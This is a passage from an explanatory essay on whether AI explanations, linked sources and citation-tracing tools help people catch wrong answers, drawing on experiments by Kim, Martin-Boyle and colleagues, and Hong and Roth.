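| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources led to more appropriate reliance, increasing acceptance of right answers by about 6 percentage points and reducing acceptance of wrong ones by 10. When participants had both explanations and sources, most of that reduction disappeared.

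The best combination depends on how often the tool is right. In the experiment, participants answered 52.6% of questions correctly with sources alone and 47.7% with explanations alone. If Theta had been right nine times out of ten and participants had accepted its answers at the same rates, they would have answered about 69% correctly with sources and 72% with explanations. When the tool is seldom wrong, a persuasive explanation does little damage to average accuracy, but it still makes errors harder to notice. Participants who saw explanations were more confident in their final answers even when Theta was wrong.

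Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions that revealed the error. In the example about Brazil, Theta answered yes but then put Brazil's population at 213 million and South America's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so those three questions may just have been easier. Still, a model that wrote more consistent explanations without correcting its answers would have removed a useful clue.

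Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link to a source, and only 45 did so every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not click. People chose whether to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference. The linked pages were generally accurate, but participants who opened them were still wrong most of the time.

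Kim and colleagues had collected the links separately and attached them to Theta's answers afterwards, so the sources had not shaped the explanations. Unfaithful citations can therefore still help people catch errors. They help most with a question such as Brazil's population, where almost any good source will expose a wrong answer, and less when trials disagree and the tool cites only those that match its answer.

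### Researchers editing a draft

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public whose answers had no consequences for them. Researchers know how to read a paper, and their names appear on what they write, so they might check more carefully.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against likely criticism. Participants could ask a chatbot questions while they worked. For one draft, they could click a sentence in the chatbot's answer to see the matching source text. For the other, they used the PaperTrail tool, which splits each answer into separate claims, matches them to evidence in the papers, and marks in red any relevant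 claims the answer left out.

Participants trusted the language model significantly less after using PaperTrail, but their confidence in their final texts and the amount they changed the drafts were about the same. Martin-Boyle and colleagues call this a gap between trust and behaviour. They attribute it to limited time and to the effort of working through so much information, which some participants found cluttered.

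The number of changes is a crude measure of reliance, however. The researchers counted the characters that participants added, deleted or replaced. In a draft about amlodipine, correcting the size of a fall in blood pressure from "12 points" to "2 points" takes one deletion, while rewriting a paragraph for style takes hundreds of changes and may leave the error in place. PaperTrail could have helped participants make better corrections without making them edit more. With only 26 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect. The researchers excluded another 12 people who finished it, for reasons such as rushing or technical delays.

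The participants were experienced researchers but not specialists in this subject, since the study excluded anyone who knew the papers well. They had about 20 minutes for each draft and would not have to publish the result. A doctor who must defend a treatment decision has a stronger reason to check, though on a busy day she may have less time.

PaperTrail's display is also an explanation that may need checking, because a language model extracts the claims from the papers. In two tests, the model recovered 62% and 88% of the claims in existing data sets. The lower figure may partly reflect errors in the data set, which another model had written. The display marks omitted claims in red, but it cannot mark a claim that the model failed to extract, so a user who sees no red may wrongly conclude that the answer is complete.

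### Predicting a model's next answer

Explanations might also help by teaching users how a model tends to answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer to it, then asked them to predict the model's answer to a related question. The volunteers predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

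The rise in accuracy is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could well be chance. On the measure Mayne and colleagues used, it is a gain of about 5%, compared with the 11–37% they found when other language models made the predictions. The two studies used different questions and models, but Hong and Roth also tried language models as judges. Explanations raised the stronger judge's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and the weaker one's by about 30. The judges could decline to guess, so part of their gain may have come from answering more often. They also matched the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time. An explanation that helps a language model predict another model may therefore help a person much less.

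The volunteers' written reasons for their predictions suggest what went wrong. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the second question, but were less useful when that question changed a condition they had not mentioned. Sometimes a convincing detail led volunteers to abandon a correct prediction. For example, one volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and took this as a sign that GPT-4 would class police work as dangerous.

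The rise in confidence is the more worrying result for research tools. If Elicit excludes a trial because its participants are too young, the doctor may feel sure that the tool will keep a similar trial in older patients. Hong and Roth's volunteers also became much surer of their predictions, but their accuracy improved little or not at all. The study had no group that considered the questions a second time without explanations, so some of the added confidence may have come from the second look.

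### The cost of checking

An unfaithful explanation may still be useful if it makes an answer easier to check. When Elicit gives the average age of 62 as its reason for excluding a trial, a doctor can find that number in the abstract and decide whether the patients are too young, without knowing whether the number influenced the model. A quotation linked to its place in the paper saves even more time, because she doesn't have to search for the passage.

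Citations that open at the right sentence could save a lot of time. Suppose a report on amlodipine has 40 citations. If the doctor needs five minutes to find the relevant passage in each paper, checking them all will take more than three hours. If each citation opens at that passage and she needs only 30 seconds, it will take 20 minutes. That is still much longer than the typical Scholar QA session, so she would probably check only the few claims that affect her decision, but she would be more likely to check them than if she had to search each paper.

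The evidence is mixed on whether people take advantage of easier checking. Scholar QA puts its excerpts one click away, and users opened them more often as they gained experience. In Kim's experiment, participants could also open a source with one click, but most never did. Those who did spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question, compared with 1.1 minutes for those who did not, so even a short check roughly doubled the time. PaperTrail made each claim easier to trace but gave users many more claims to look at. A tool that marked the three claims most likely to be wrong might save more effort than one that annotated all 40, provided it identified them correctly.

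Easier checks can also direct attention to the wrong place. A quotation takes the doctor straight to the sentence on the average fall in blood pressure, and she may never read the warning that only a handful of the participants were over 80. She might have come across it if she had read the paper to find the figure herself. She would still have to run her own search to find out whether the tool has missed an unfavourable trial.
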